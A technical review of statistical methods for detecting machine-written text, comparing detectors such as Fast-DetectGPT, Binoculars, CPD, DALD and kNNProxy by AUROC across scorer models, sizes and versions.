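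Bao and colleagues report that machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts close to 0. But when the same model does both the scoring and the sampling, the numerator averages exactly 0 for text sampled directly from that model. To score 3, a text's tokens must be more probable under the scoring model than the sampling model's own tokens are on average. Sampling at a low temperature has this effect because it favours likely tokens. Bao and colleagues suspect that chat training does too, and suggest this as a reason why ChatGPT's text was easier to detect than GPT-3's.

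In Tang and colleagues' tests with Falcon-7B in both roles, centring raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 on HART and from 0.56 to 0.73 on DetectRL-X, but left it at 0.43 on GEN. GEN includes the GPT-OSS-20B texts on which plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03. Allowing for the scorer's uncertainty does not correct that kind of mismatch between the source model and the scoring model.

Hans and colleagues' results also vary by source model. Binoculars missed 4 of 129 new texts from Gemini but 75 of 129 from GPT-4, although it had detected about 90% of the GPT-4 texts in an existing dataset with the same kind of prompts. Even after centring, some famous human texts that the models have memorised still score as machine-written.

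### Context Perturbation Discrepancy takes the context away

Tang and colleagues' own detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), uses a single model and scores each token twice. The first prediction, $p_t$, uses all the text before position $t$. The second, $q_t$, uses only the last $k$ tokens, and in the main experiments $k$ is 1. The gain is the increase in a token's log probability when the earlier context comes back. CPD centres this gain:

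$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t), \qquad \mathrm{CPD}(x) = \frac{\sum_t \delta_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p_t}\!\big[\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\big]}}$$

The divergence appears because it is, by definition, the average gain over tokens drawn from $p_t$. (A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.)

The base model in the table gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 given the full context. If their probabilities are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 given only the previous token, the full context raises A's log-probability by 0.69 nats and lowers B's and C's by 0.41 each. The expected gain is 0.14 nats, so A is 0.55 above it and B and C are 0.55 below it. The standard deviation is also 0.55, so the CPD score is +1 for A and −1 for B and C.

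On GEN, CPD with Falcon-7B reached an AUROC of 0.94, and even on the GPT-OSS-20B texts it reached 0.78. Removing the centring, with no other change, lowers the AUROC on GEN to 0.58. Replacing the variance in the denominator with the number of tokens makes almost no difference.

The centred gain is the centred log likelihood with full context minus the centred log likelihood with a single token of context. Tang and colleagues found that this subtraction cancels some of the variation among texts by the same kind of author, which makes human and machine text easier to tell apart. On GEN, the full-context part alone had an AUROC of 0.42, while the short-context part alone, with its sign reversed, had 0.93. Machine-written words there were harder to predict from the previous token than the scorer's full-context prediction implied. On HART, the full-context part was stronger, at 0.88 against 0.65,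 and the combination reached 0.98.

CPD is less robust to tampering. On DetectRL-X, deleting characters from the machine texts cut CPD's true positive rate from 66% to 21% at a 5% false positive rate.

### Should the scorer be a base or an instruction-tuned model?

In one large comparison, plain likelihood worked better when the scoring model was instruction-tuned. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averaged AUROC and F1, another accuracy measure, over the tasks of the DetectRL benchmark. Replacing Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version raised the average from 66.4 to 77.5, and the same change with Gemma-2-2B raised it from 65.7 to 72.5. Most machine text in DetectRL comes from chat models, and an instruction-tuned scorer probably predicts their word choices better.

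For one-model Fast-DetectGPT the results were mixed. The instruction-tuned version helped with Gemma (63.1 to 67.6) and hurt with Llama (63.8 to 59.8).

Two other findings seem to contradict each other. Hans and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-7B on a set of instructions and used it as the Binoculars performer after 0, 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 training steps. Their last point was Falcon-7B-Instruct, which was released separately and isn't a later stage of the same training run. Detection improved almost steadily with training. Tang and colleagues, however, found that replacing Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct lowered CPD's AUROC on GEN from 0.942 to 0.804. The average score of human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49, closer to the average for machine texts, which hardly moved (4.57 to 4.62).

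The two experiments changed different things. Hans and colleagues tuned only the performer and kept the base model as the observer, so the probabilities that weight the alternatives stayed the same. CPD has only one model, so replacing it changes the score and the baseline together. Tang and colleagues' results for Fast-DetectGPT on GEN allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of change:

| Sampling model | Scoring model | AUROC on GEN |
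|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B | 0.43 |
| Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.47 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.21 |

Using the tuned model only for scoring raised the AUROC slightly, while using it in both roles halved it. All three values are below 0.5, so the score in the last row separates human from machine text well, but in the wrong order. The mixed pair beat the base model alone on HART (0.91 against 0.88) but lost to it on DetectRL-X (0.69 against 0.73).

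What pushed the human scores up under CPD is less clear. For an author with probabilities $r$, the average deviation at a position is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,q_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

Instruction tuning could raise this for human text by making the one-token prediction $q_t$ match human writing less well, which would be unsurprising because developers tune these models on whole conversations. But Tang and colleagues did not measure the three terms separately, and the score's denominator also changes with the model.

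Liu and colleagues go a step further and make the difference between the two versions the entire score:

$$r(x) = \log p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)$$

Their justification comes from the theory of chat training. In this theory, the ideal tuned model multiplies the base model's probability for each text by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescales the results. The reward measures how much people like the text, and $\beta$ controls how far the tuned model may move from the base. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log ratio, plus a constant. The score also resembles the ideal likelihood ratio, with the tuned model standing in for the machine and the base model for human writing.

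This score averaged 91.8 on DetectRL with the Llama-3.2-1B pair, ahead of Binoculars at 87.7. With the Gemma-2-2B pair, it averaged 77.1, slightly behind Binoculars at 77.8. The choice of model family affected the average far more than the choice of formula.

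## Are small scoring models better detectors than large ones?

In 2023, small scoring models seemed clearly better at detection than large ones. In most newer tests, size alone makes little difference, but changing the scoring model's version or instruction tuning can have a large effect.

The claim that small scorers are better comes from Mireshghallah and colleagues, who got an AUROC of 0.81 detecting ChatGPT's writing with OPT-125M and 0.45 with GPT-J-6B. The number in each model's name is how many parameters (values learned in training) it has, in millions (M) or billions (B).

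### The 2023 experiment

Mireshghallah and colleagues used 23 scorers with between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters, from the OPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia and GPT-2 families. The 15 source models came from the same families, plus GPT-3 and ChatGPT. For each test, they took 300 human passages and had the source model write a continuation from the first 20 tokens of each. They then computed the DetectGPT statistic for all 600 texts with each scorer and averaged the results over two datasets, SQuAD (encyclopedia passages) and WritingPrompts (short stories).

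OPT-125M was the best fully trained scorer. On average, its AUROC was within 0.07 of what the source models achieved on their own text. OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, reached 0.91 on its own text but only 0.67 on GPT-3's and 0.58 on ChatGPT's. OPT-125M reached 0.81 on ChatGPT's text, and chance variation of about 0.02 can't explain that difference. Large scorers did worst on text from small source models.

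Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested partly trained scorers. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, published copies of each model saved during training, called checkpoints. A model's checkpoints differ in how long they were trained but have the same size and training data. The experiment used those from 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000 steps, the last being the finished model.

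For each Pythia model compared across training checkpoints, the final checkpoint was the worst detector and one of the middle checkpoints was the best. The gap between the two was wider for larger models. After 5,000, 10,000 or 50,000 training steps, Pythia-160M came within 0.05 of the source models' own detection performance, slightly closer than OPT-125M did. Some partly trained scorers detected GPT-J-6B's text better than GPT-J-6B itself did.

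So detection can get worse even when the scoring model's size stays the same. Small models and partly trained ones both predict text less well than large, fully trained ones, and this weaker prediction may matter more than the parameter count. But a scorer still has to predict text well enough to distinguish the two kinds of author, which may be why the middle checkpoints beat the earliest ones.

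### Why would a better predictor be a worse detector?

Mireshghallah and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. First, a large scorer assigns higher likelihood to human writing than a small one does, so machine text stands out less. Second, scorers assign high likelihood to text from models of their own size or larger, but lower likelihood to text from smaller models. A small scorer can therefore detect text from more source models.

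The following average surprisals, in nats per token, are invented to show how this could work.

| Scorer | Human text | Text from a small source | Text from a large source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Large | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Human text has a surprisal 0.5 nats lower under the large scorer than under the small one, because the large scorer has learned more about human writing. Text from the large source also has a lower surprisal under the large scorer. Text from the small source has a higher one, because it contains mistakes that the small scorer would also make but the large scorer wouldn't. The small scorer gives both kinds of machine text a lower surprisal than human text. The large scorer does this only for text from the large source. It gives text from the small source a higher surprisal than human text, and so ranks it as more likely to be human.

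The plots in the paper support the first part. They show the mean likelihood and mean DetectGPT score for OPT-125M, OPT-350M and OPT-6.7B on text from all 15 sources. OPT-6.7B gives human text a higher likelihood than OPT-125M does. On average, OPT-125M consistently scores machine text higher than human text, while OPT-6.7B usually scores it about the same or lower. Raw likelihood and the DetectGPT score follow the same pattern, so DetectGPT's rewording step probably isn't the cause.

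The ChatGPT results don't fit the second part well. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's size, but Mireshghallah and colleagues plotted it as the largest source model. If a scorer reliably gave high likelihood to text from larger models, GPT-J-6B and OPT-6.7B should both have detected ChatGPT's text well, but they scored 0.45 and 0.58.

Newer results have similar exceptions. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma-7B on Reddit text. The AUROC was 0.77 for GPT-2 and 0.99 for Llama-3-8B, as the explanation would suggest, but only 0.48 for GPT-4 Turbo. The AUROC of 0.03 that Tang and colleagues got with Falcon-7B on GPT-OSS-20B is another awkward case, since the source has more parameters than the scorer. (GPT-OSS-20B uses only about 3.6 billion of them for each token, so it's unclear which count should matter.)

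We therefore can't reliably tell from a source model's size whether a particular scorer will detect its text. It is much safer to claim only that models that predict text better assign higher probability to human writing.

### Do reading times support the explanation?

Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people spend reading each word, since readers tend to slow down at unexpected words. Some of these studies used the same model families as Mireshghallah and colleagues and also found that larger models did worse, in this case at predicting reading times.

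*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. The lower a model's perplexity, the worse its surprisal predicted how long people took to read. This held without exception in both sets and matched earlier findings for GPT-2.

Estimates from the larger models predicted reading times that were too short for names and too long for function words such as modals and conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorize sequences from their training data. A model that has seen a politician's full name thousands of times may find the surname almost certain after the first name, while a human reader still needs time to process it.

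*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that early studies found larger models and better next-word predictors fit reading times best. Later work found that as models get stronger, their surprisal captures less of the effect of probability on reading. The better the language model, the more reading-time predictions improve from adding simple statistics, such as how common a word is by itself or after the previous word.

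These studies give independent evidence that some human writing is more predictable to large models than to people. This fits the first part of Mireshghallah and colleagues' explanation and suggests that names are one example.

The reading studies are much weaker evidence about detection, because none of them involve machine-written text. A scorer could make human writing more predictable and machine writing even more so, which would improve detection. Reading times also reflect what readers expect, whereas a detector scores the words writers choose. As the three-token language showed, being more humanlike doesn't in itself make a scorer a better detector.

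### What do newer size comparisons find?

Most detectors in 2026 work under different conditions from those in the 2023 experiment. ChatGPT was the only chat model among the 15 sources, and every source continued a human passage instead of answering a request. The AUROCs were all computed with a single detection statistic, and the source models are now old. Newer comparisons use more text from chat models and several kinds of detector.

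In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) measured plain perplexity with five scoring models on two test sets. One, drawn from the HC3 collection, pairs human answers to questions with ChatGPT's answers. The other, ELI5, pairs Reddit answers with answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The human and machine answers have similar lengths, so a detector can't succeed just because chatbots write more.

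| Scorer | Parameters | AUROC, ChatGPT | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.892 | 0.931 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 125M | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3B | 0.900 | 0.926 |

In both families, the smaller scorers did slightly better on ChatGPT's text and the larger ones slightly better on Mistral's. These trends are probably real, because the test sets contain 9,242 and 5,716 texts, and at those sizes chance typically moves an AUROC by only 0.003 or 0.004. On ChatGPT's text, the smallest GPT-2 beat the largest by only 0.018, whereas OPT-125M beat OPT-6.7B by 0.23 in the 2023 experiment.

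The same paper gives the median perplexity of each kind of text, which makes it possible to check whether human writing gains most from a larger scorer. The logarithms of those medians, in nats per token, are:

| Text | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, HC3 | 3.79 | 3.27 | −0.52 |
| ChatGPT answers, HC3 | 2.43 | 1.85 | −0.58 |
| Human answers, ELI5 | 3.70 | 3.22 | −0.48 |
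| Mistral-7B answers, ELI5 | 2.89 | 2.30 | −0.59 |

Human writing is more predictable under GPT-2 XL, as Mireshghallah and colleagues would expect. But the predictability of machine text increased even more, so the gap between the typical human text and the typical machine text widened on both sets. The same happened with GPT-Neo. The AUROC on ChatGPT's text still fell slightly, presumably because the scores also became more spread out or changed in the tails.

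Baidya and colleagues also tried a detector that subtracts a small model's log probability from a large model's. Its AUROC was 0.50 on ChatGPT's text, so the difference did not help identify whether ChatGPT had written a text. The AUROC was 0.69 on Mistral's text, which is consistent with larger scorers being better at detecting it.

This comparison doesn't show how very large scorers perform, because its largest scorer has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than Mistral-7B and probably ChatGPT. It therefore doesn't test a large scorer on text from a smaller model, which gave the worst results in the 2023 experiment.

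Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, tested several detectors with scorers from newer families. These AUROCs are averages over five test settings from the benchmarks DetectRL, RealDet and RAID:

| Detector | Llama-3.2, 1B to 3B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.815 to 0.809 | 0.754 to 0.746 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.892 to 0.888 | 0.708 to 0.712 |
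| Binoculars | 0.902 to 0.898 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| Tuned-to-base log ratio | 0.936 to 0.927 | 0.714 to 0.599 |

For the first three detectors, doubling or tripling the number of parameters changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. Choosing Llama-3.2 over Qwen2.5 changed it by at least 0.06, and by about 0.2 for Binoculars.

The exception is the log ratio, which lost more than 0.11 when the Qwen pair grew from 1.5B to 3B. A detector that Bao, Ren and colleagues propose also did worse with the larger Qwen pair, falling from 0.768 to 0.717. It uses a similar ratio, but first adds a generic sentence that presents the text as an AI assistant's answer.

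Liu and colleagues, who introduced the log-ratio detector, also found that smaller model pairs did better in three families. Moving to a larger pair lowered their 100-point average of AUROC and F1 by 0.2 points with Qwen2 (0.5B to 1.5B), 3.6 with Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 1.5B) and 0.7 with Llama-3.2 (1B to 3B). Small pairs seem better for this detector, though usually not by much. Both models in the pair changed at once, so it's unclear from these results whether the tuned model or the base model causes the loss.

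These newer comparisons cover a narrow range of model sizes. Llama-3.2-3B has about three times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, while OPT-6.7B has more than 50 times as many as OPT-125M, so a weak trend could add up over the wider range. As a rough extrapolation, if plain likelihood lost another 0.006 each time a Llama scorer tripled in size, it would lose about 0.02 over the whole OPT range, still less than a tenth of the drop in 2023.

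### What else changes when the scorer gets larger?

The small and large models in a comparison often also differ in release, training data and tuning. These differences can easily produce what looks like a size effect.

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same size, and Meta released them about three months apart. In Bao, Ren and colleagues' tests, replacing the older model with the newer one reduced the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.769 for plain likelihood, from 0.896 to 0.852 for Fast-DetectGPT, and from 0.949 to 0.857 for the log ratio. These drops are all much larger than the differences between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2.

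The apparent effect of size in the Llama results therefore depends on which 8B model is used. With Fast-DetectGPT, the 1B and 3B scorers reached 0.892 and 0.888. Detection appears to decline with size if the 8B scorer is Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 0.852, but size appears irrelevant if it is Llama-3-8B, which reached 0.896.

Newer versions also did worse in Liu and colleagues' tests. Moving from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 lowered the log-ratio detector's average by 9.6 points at 0.5B and 12.9 at 1.5B. Moving from Gemma-2B to Gemma-2-2B, a later release of similar size, lowered it by 6.7. But a newer small scorer can beat an older large one, as Llama-3.2-1B beat Falcon-7B in Bao, Ren and colleagues' likelihood test.

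It is not always clear what makes one scorer stronger than another. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* found that GPT-J-6B gave better results than Gemma-7B or Llama-3-8B, and attributed this to GPT-J-6B being the stronger model. That explanation is doubtful if "stronger" means better at predicting text, because GPT-J-6B dates from 2021 and the other two from 2024. Most of the source models were also older, which may have helped GPT-J-6B.

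Instruction tuning can matter even more than the version. *kNNProxy* (2026) presents a method that uses stored text to bring a scorer's predictions closer to those of the source model. Its average AUROC over five source models was 0.836 with Falcon-7B and 0.953 with Falcon-7B-Instruct. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached 0.941. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B with the base Falcon would suggest that smaller scorers are better, while comparing it with the tuned Falcon would suggest the opposite. (Tuning doesn't always help, as the mixed results for one-model Fast-DetectGPT show.)

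Training length is the hardest of these factors to check in newer models, because developers usually publish only the finished version. Pythia's checkpoints make it possible to isolate the effect of training length, but the 2026 comparisons don't repeat that test on text from current chat models. Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Meta used up to nine trillion tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, about 30 times as many as EleutherAI used for each Pythia model. If fitting human text too closely is what makes a model a worse detector, a modern 1B model might already behave like a large model from 2023. That would explain why the newer comparisons find so little difference between model sizes, but they would also show little difference if size never had much effect.

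Small scorers still need less compute. With Fast-DetectGPT, Llama-3.2-1B came within 0.005 of Llama-3-8B's average AUROC with about an eighth of the parameters. This applies to detecting machine-written text, whereas in membership inference, larger target models tend to be easier to test because they memorize more of their training data.

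## Must the scoring model resemble the model that wrote the text?

A model usually detects its own text better than other models do. But a scoring model from a different developer can do nearly as well, and shared training data or architecture poorly predicts which scorers will.

In 2023 Mireshghallah and colleagues concluded that it matters little whether the scorer and the source share training data or architecture. Sun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in February 2026, finding that the affinity between scorer and source is decisive when the source is unknown.

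The 2023 conclusion rests on comparisons such as one using text from OPT-6.7B. On that text, OPT-6.7B itself had an AUROC of 0.91, and the other OPT models had 0.87 to 0.89. GPT-Neo-125M, which comes from another developer but has overlapping training data, had 0.86. The GPT-2 model of the same size, which has different training data, had 0.84. Using the unrelated GPT-2 model instead of another OPT model therefore lowered the AUROC by at most 0.05, and about 0.02 of that could be chance.

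### Nine models score one another's text

Sun and colleagues took nine open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote continuations of 500 BBC news articles from their first 30 tokens. Each then scored all nine sets of continuations, with the original articles as the human text. The table gives the average AUROC for five kinds of score. (A token's rank is its place in the scorer's list of predictions.)

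| Score | Matched scorer | Mismatched scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm of rank | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.71 |

With mismatched scorers, plain likelihood gave a slightly inverted signal on average. This average doesn't show how informative each scorer was. If one scorer has an AUROC of 0.9 and another has 0.1, their average is 0.5, even though both separate the two kinds of text well.

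Entropy did better when the scoring model differed from the model that wrote the text. Entropy measures only the scoring model's uncertainty at each position, not the probability of the token that comes next, so a scoring model that better predicts the source's word choices does not directly improve it.

The second decimal place in these averages isn't reliable. A chart in the same paper shows 0.74 for mismatched Fast-DetectGPT, and the paper's lists of models also differ. The matrix of results includes GPT-OSS-20B, while the description of the experiment has Llama-3-8B instead.

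The matrix shows which scorers worked for which sources. These are the results for Fast-DetectGPT:

| Source model | Itself as scorer | Best other scorer | Worst other scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.97 | OPT-2.7B, 0.95 | GPT-2 XL and GPT-OSS-20B, 0.70 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.96 | GPT-J-6B, 0.81 | GPT-2 XL, 0.47 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.98 | GPT-OSS-20B, 0.93 | GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen-3B, 0.54 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.99 | Qwen-3B, 0.95 | GPT-J-6B, 0.58 |
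| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.97 | GPT-J-6B, 0.84 | GPT-2 XL, 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.68 | Qwen-3B, 0.88 | GPT-NeoX-20B, 0.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.99 | OPT-2.7B, 0.87 | Falcon-7B, 0.49 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.98 | GPT-Neo-2.7B, 0.86 | Qwen-3B, 0.57 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.96 | OPT-2.7B, 0.94 | GPT-OSS-20B, 0.64 |

Sun and colleagues write that models with a shared architectural lineage, such as GPT-Neo and GPT-J, detect each other's text well, but their results contradict this. GPT-Neo had an AUROC of 0.61 on GPT-J's text, and GPT-J had 0.58 on GPT-Neo's. EleutherAI developed GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B and trained all three on the Pile. The six pairings among these models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.72 for all mismatched pairings.

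Several of the best substitutes have no obvious connection to the source. Qwen-3B comes from Alibaba, yet it was the best scorer for GPT-Neo's text apart from GPT-Neo itself. Swapping the scorer and the source can also change the result. OPT-2.7B reached 0.95 on DeepSeek's text, but DeepSeek reached only 0.62 on OPT's.

Five of the other eight scorers outperformed GPT-OSS-20B on its own text. OpenAI trained it to answer in a fixed conversation format, so it may predict plain news text poorly, even its own. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

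### How good is the best scorer for a commercial model?

Sun and colleagues also tested their open models on MIRAGE, a benchmark with text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and other families. They used Fast-DetectGPT and recorded the best and worst scorer for each family. The best scorers averaged 0.93, the worst averaged 0.47, and the average over all scorers was 0.65. They conclude that a diverse pool typically contains a well-matched scorer for any given text.

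The 0.93 is a ceiling that an operator couldn't expect to reach, because the researchers had to know which texts came from each family and which came from people to find the best scorer for that family. Adding scorers to the pool can also raise the maximum but not lower it. In a plot from the same paper that covers ten scorers instead of nine, the best scorers average 0.97 and the worst 0.41.

AUROCs around 0.2 are inverted signals, although Sun and colleagues describe them as near-random. The lowest value in the plot is 0.15, for text from DeepSeek's commercial models, and reversing the decision rule would raise it to 0.85. An operator would need labelled examples to know that the rule should be reversed.

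In a realistic comparison, the operator would choose one scoring model and keep it. Sun and colleagues found Llama-3-8B the most consistent of the ten scoring models they tested. With Fast-DetectGPT, it averaged 0.81 on EvoBench, a different benchmark that covers successive versions of seven model families.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two papers' findings on family resemblance are closer than their conclusions suggest. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a mismatched scorer did only slightly better when it was related to the source model, and in the later matrix the EleutherAI models did no better on text from related models.

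The main disagreement is over how much performance drops when the scoring model differs from the source model. In the 2023 experiment, the best single scorer came within 0.07 of what the source models achieved on their own text. In the 2026 matrix, the best single scorer, Qwen-3B, averaged 0.76 on the other eight models' text, compared with the 0.94 those models averaged on their own.

Scorer size may explain part of the gap. The 2023 experiment included scorers with as few as 70 million parameters, and its largest scorers also did badly on other models' text. The 2026 pool has no scorer under 1.5 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL, the smallest model in that pool, averaged 0.63 on other models' text, the lowest in the pool.

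The studies also used different detection statistics. Mireshghallah and colleagues used DetectGPT, which compares a text with reworded copies that stay the same when the scorer changes. In Fast-DetectGPT, changing the scorer also changes the baseline if the same model scores the text and generates the alternatives it is compared with, as seems to be the case in the 2026 comparison. This can't fully explain the difference in results either, since plain likelihood has no baseline and its performance dropped more.

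The experiments also used different texts. The 2023 results are averaged over encyclopedia passages and short stories, while the 2026 matrix covers only news. Text from newer models such as DeepSeek and Qwen might be harder for mismatched scorers to detect, but GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which appear in both studies, also did badly on each other's text in 2026. The obvious way to find out why the results differ would be to rerun one study's models with the other's texts and detector, but nobody has done this.

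A low AUROC doesn't show that the scorer is too unlike the source. In *MOSAIC*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2024) tested Binoculars, which uses two models in different roles, with different pairings of four Falcon models (7B and 40B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions). On GPT-4's text, the AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.97 depending on the pairing. All four models come from the same family, so differences in their similarity to GPT-4 are unlikely to explain such a wide range. For each of the 11 sources tested, the best pairing combined a base model with an instruction-tuned one.

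### Five ways to reduce the mismatch

Researchers have nevertheless tried to make the scorer more like the source. Sun and colleagues choose a different scorer for each text. *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains the scorer on the source's writing, and *kNNProxy* uses examples of that writing to adjust the scorer's predictions. Dubois and colleagues combine several scorers. *Glimpse* uses a commercial model as the scorer and estimates the probabilities that the model's interface leaves out.

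| Method | What the operator needs from source models |
|---|---|
| DetectRouter (routing) | text from many models, scored by every scorer in the pool |
| DALD (fine-tuning) | a few thousand texts from one or more source models |
| kNNProxy (lookup) | a large collection of text from one or more source models |
| MOSAIC (pooling) | nothing, but some human text helps |
| Glimpse (estimation) | an interface that returns probabilities for supplied text |

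None of these methods requires the operator to know which model wrote the text being examined. They differ in how well they handle text from a model that was not used to prepare them.

### DetectRouter: choosing a scorer for each text

Sun and colleagues built DetectRouter around an encoder, a model that turns a text into a point in a space with many dimensions. In the first of two training stages, the open models in the pool write, polish and rewrite a total of 30,000 texts. The encoder learns to place texts by the same model close together, around that model's ten reference points.

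The second stage uses MIRAGE. Every scorer in the pool scores each text, and a formula turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_N$ into target weights:

$$Q_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

If three scorers give a text 3, 1 and 0 and the constant $T$ is 1, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training then moves the text closer to the reference points of the first scorer. After training, the encoder places each new text, and only the scorer with the nearest reference point scores it.

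With Fast-DetectGPT, routing raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 on EvoBench and from 0.70 to 0.78 on MAGE, a benchmark with older models, compared with a fixed Llama-3-8B scorer. The reported gains for some other scores are inflated. For example, routing raised the entropy score's AUROC on EvoBench from 0.37 to 0.90, a reported improvement of 139%. But 0.37 is below chance, so reversing the decision rule would have given 0.63 without routing.

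The gains depended heavily on whether the second stage had included the source's family:

| Source family | Benchmark | In second training stage? | Fixed scorer | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | EvoBench | yes | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Claude | EvoBench | yes | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 | EvoBench | yes | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FLAN | MAGE | no | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BigScience | MAGE | no | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| OPT | MAGE | no | 0.65 | 0.68 |
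| EleutherAI | MAGE | no | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Routing gained about 0.02 on average on the four families that the second stage left out. Two of them, OPT and EleutherAI, had models in the pool, so the router could have sent their text to a closely related model or even to the model that wrote it. Routing still barely improved on Llama-3-8B.

The first stage alone is a fairly direct test of choosing a scorer by resemblance, since it teaches the encoder only which open model a text is most like. This gave an AUROC of 0.73 on EvoBench, worse than always using Llama-3-8B, and 0.76 on MAGE, which was better. Most of the improvement on commercial models came from the second stage, where the router learned which scorers gave high scores to those models' text.

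A scorer can give a text high scores without closely matching the model that wrote it. One that gives high scores to everything, including human writing, would also get large weights in the formula above. The theorem that Sun and colleagues offer to support routing by divergence is too weak to rule anything out for texts of ordinary length.

### DALD: fine-tuning the scorer on the source's writing

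Zeng and colleagues collect about 5,000 prompts and responses from a source model and train an open scorer to predict the responses. They took the ChatGPT and GPT-4 examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and generated the Claude examples themselves. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights and took less than ten minutes on four graphics cards. The tuned scorer then replaces the original scorer in Fast-DetectGPT or another detector.

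Tuning Llama-2-7B raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.995 on news text from GPT-4, and from 0.80 to 0.98 on GPT-4's medical answers. Around 2,000 examples were enough for the best results. Other scorers benefited less. For GPT-Neo-2.7B on text from Claude 3, the AUROC did not rise by more than 0.01 on any of the three test sets.

A scorer tuned only on GPT-4's writing also worked on other models' text:

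| Text from Claude 3 Opus | Llama-2-7B, untuned | Tuned on GPT-4 | Tuned on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.888 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| News | 0.914 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Stories | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

If the scorer had to resemble the particular source, training on GPT-4's text should have helped much less here. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the commercial models have similar distributions. The scorer may be learning how chatbots write in general. (The advantage of training on Claude itself is too small to trust, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.94 and 0.96 for tuned scorers on Claude's medical answers.)

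Zeng and colleagues also prove that a fine-tuned scorer's detection scores will be close to the source model's. The proof assumes that fine-tuning brings the scorer's predictions close to the source model's for almost every text, and an operator would mainly want to know whether that assumption holds.

*kNNProxy*, from another group, reports smaller benefits from tuning. Across eight commercial sources, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.92 with the published tuned model and 0.89 with an untuned combination of GPT-J and GPT-Neo. On GPT-4 Turbo, the tuned model did worse than the untuned pair (0.81 against 0.85), although Zeng and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 on several later versions of GPT-4. The *kNNProxy* test apparently mixed news, stories and technical writing into one set per source, which is harder because a single threshold has to suit all of them.

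### kNNProxy: correcting predictions by lookup

*kNNProxy* leaves the scorer's weights unchanged and gives it a store of examples. To build the store, the operator runs the scorer over machine-written text and, at each position, saves the scorer's internal representation of the preceding text with the token that came next. The full store in the main experiments held about six million such pairs.

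To score a new text, the method finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and counts which tokens followed them, giving closer matches more weight. It then blends the result with the scorer's own prediction:

$$\hat p(v) = \lambda\, p_{\mathrm{scorer}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\mathrm{lookup}}(v)$$

Suppose the scorer gives the next token a probability of 0.10, but that token followed three of the four nearest stored contexts, and all four are equally close. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the blended probability is 0.425, and the token's surprisal drops from 2.30 nats to 0.86. The blended probabilities then go into Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars. The method sets $\lambda$ separately at each position and relies more on the lookup where the stored contexts are close.

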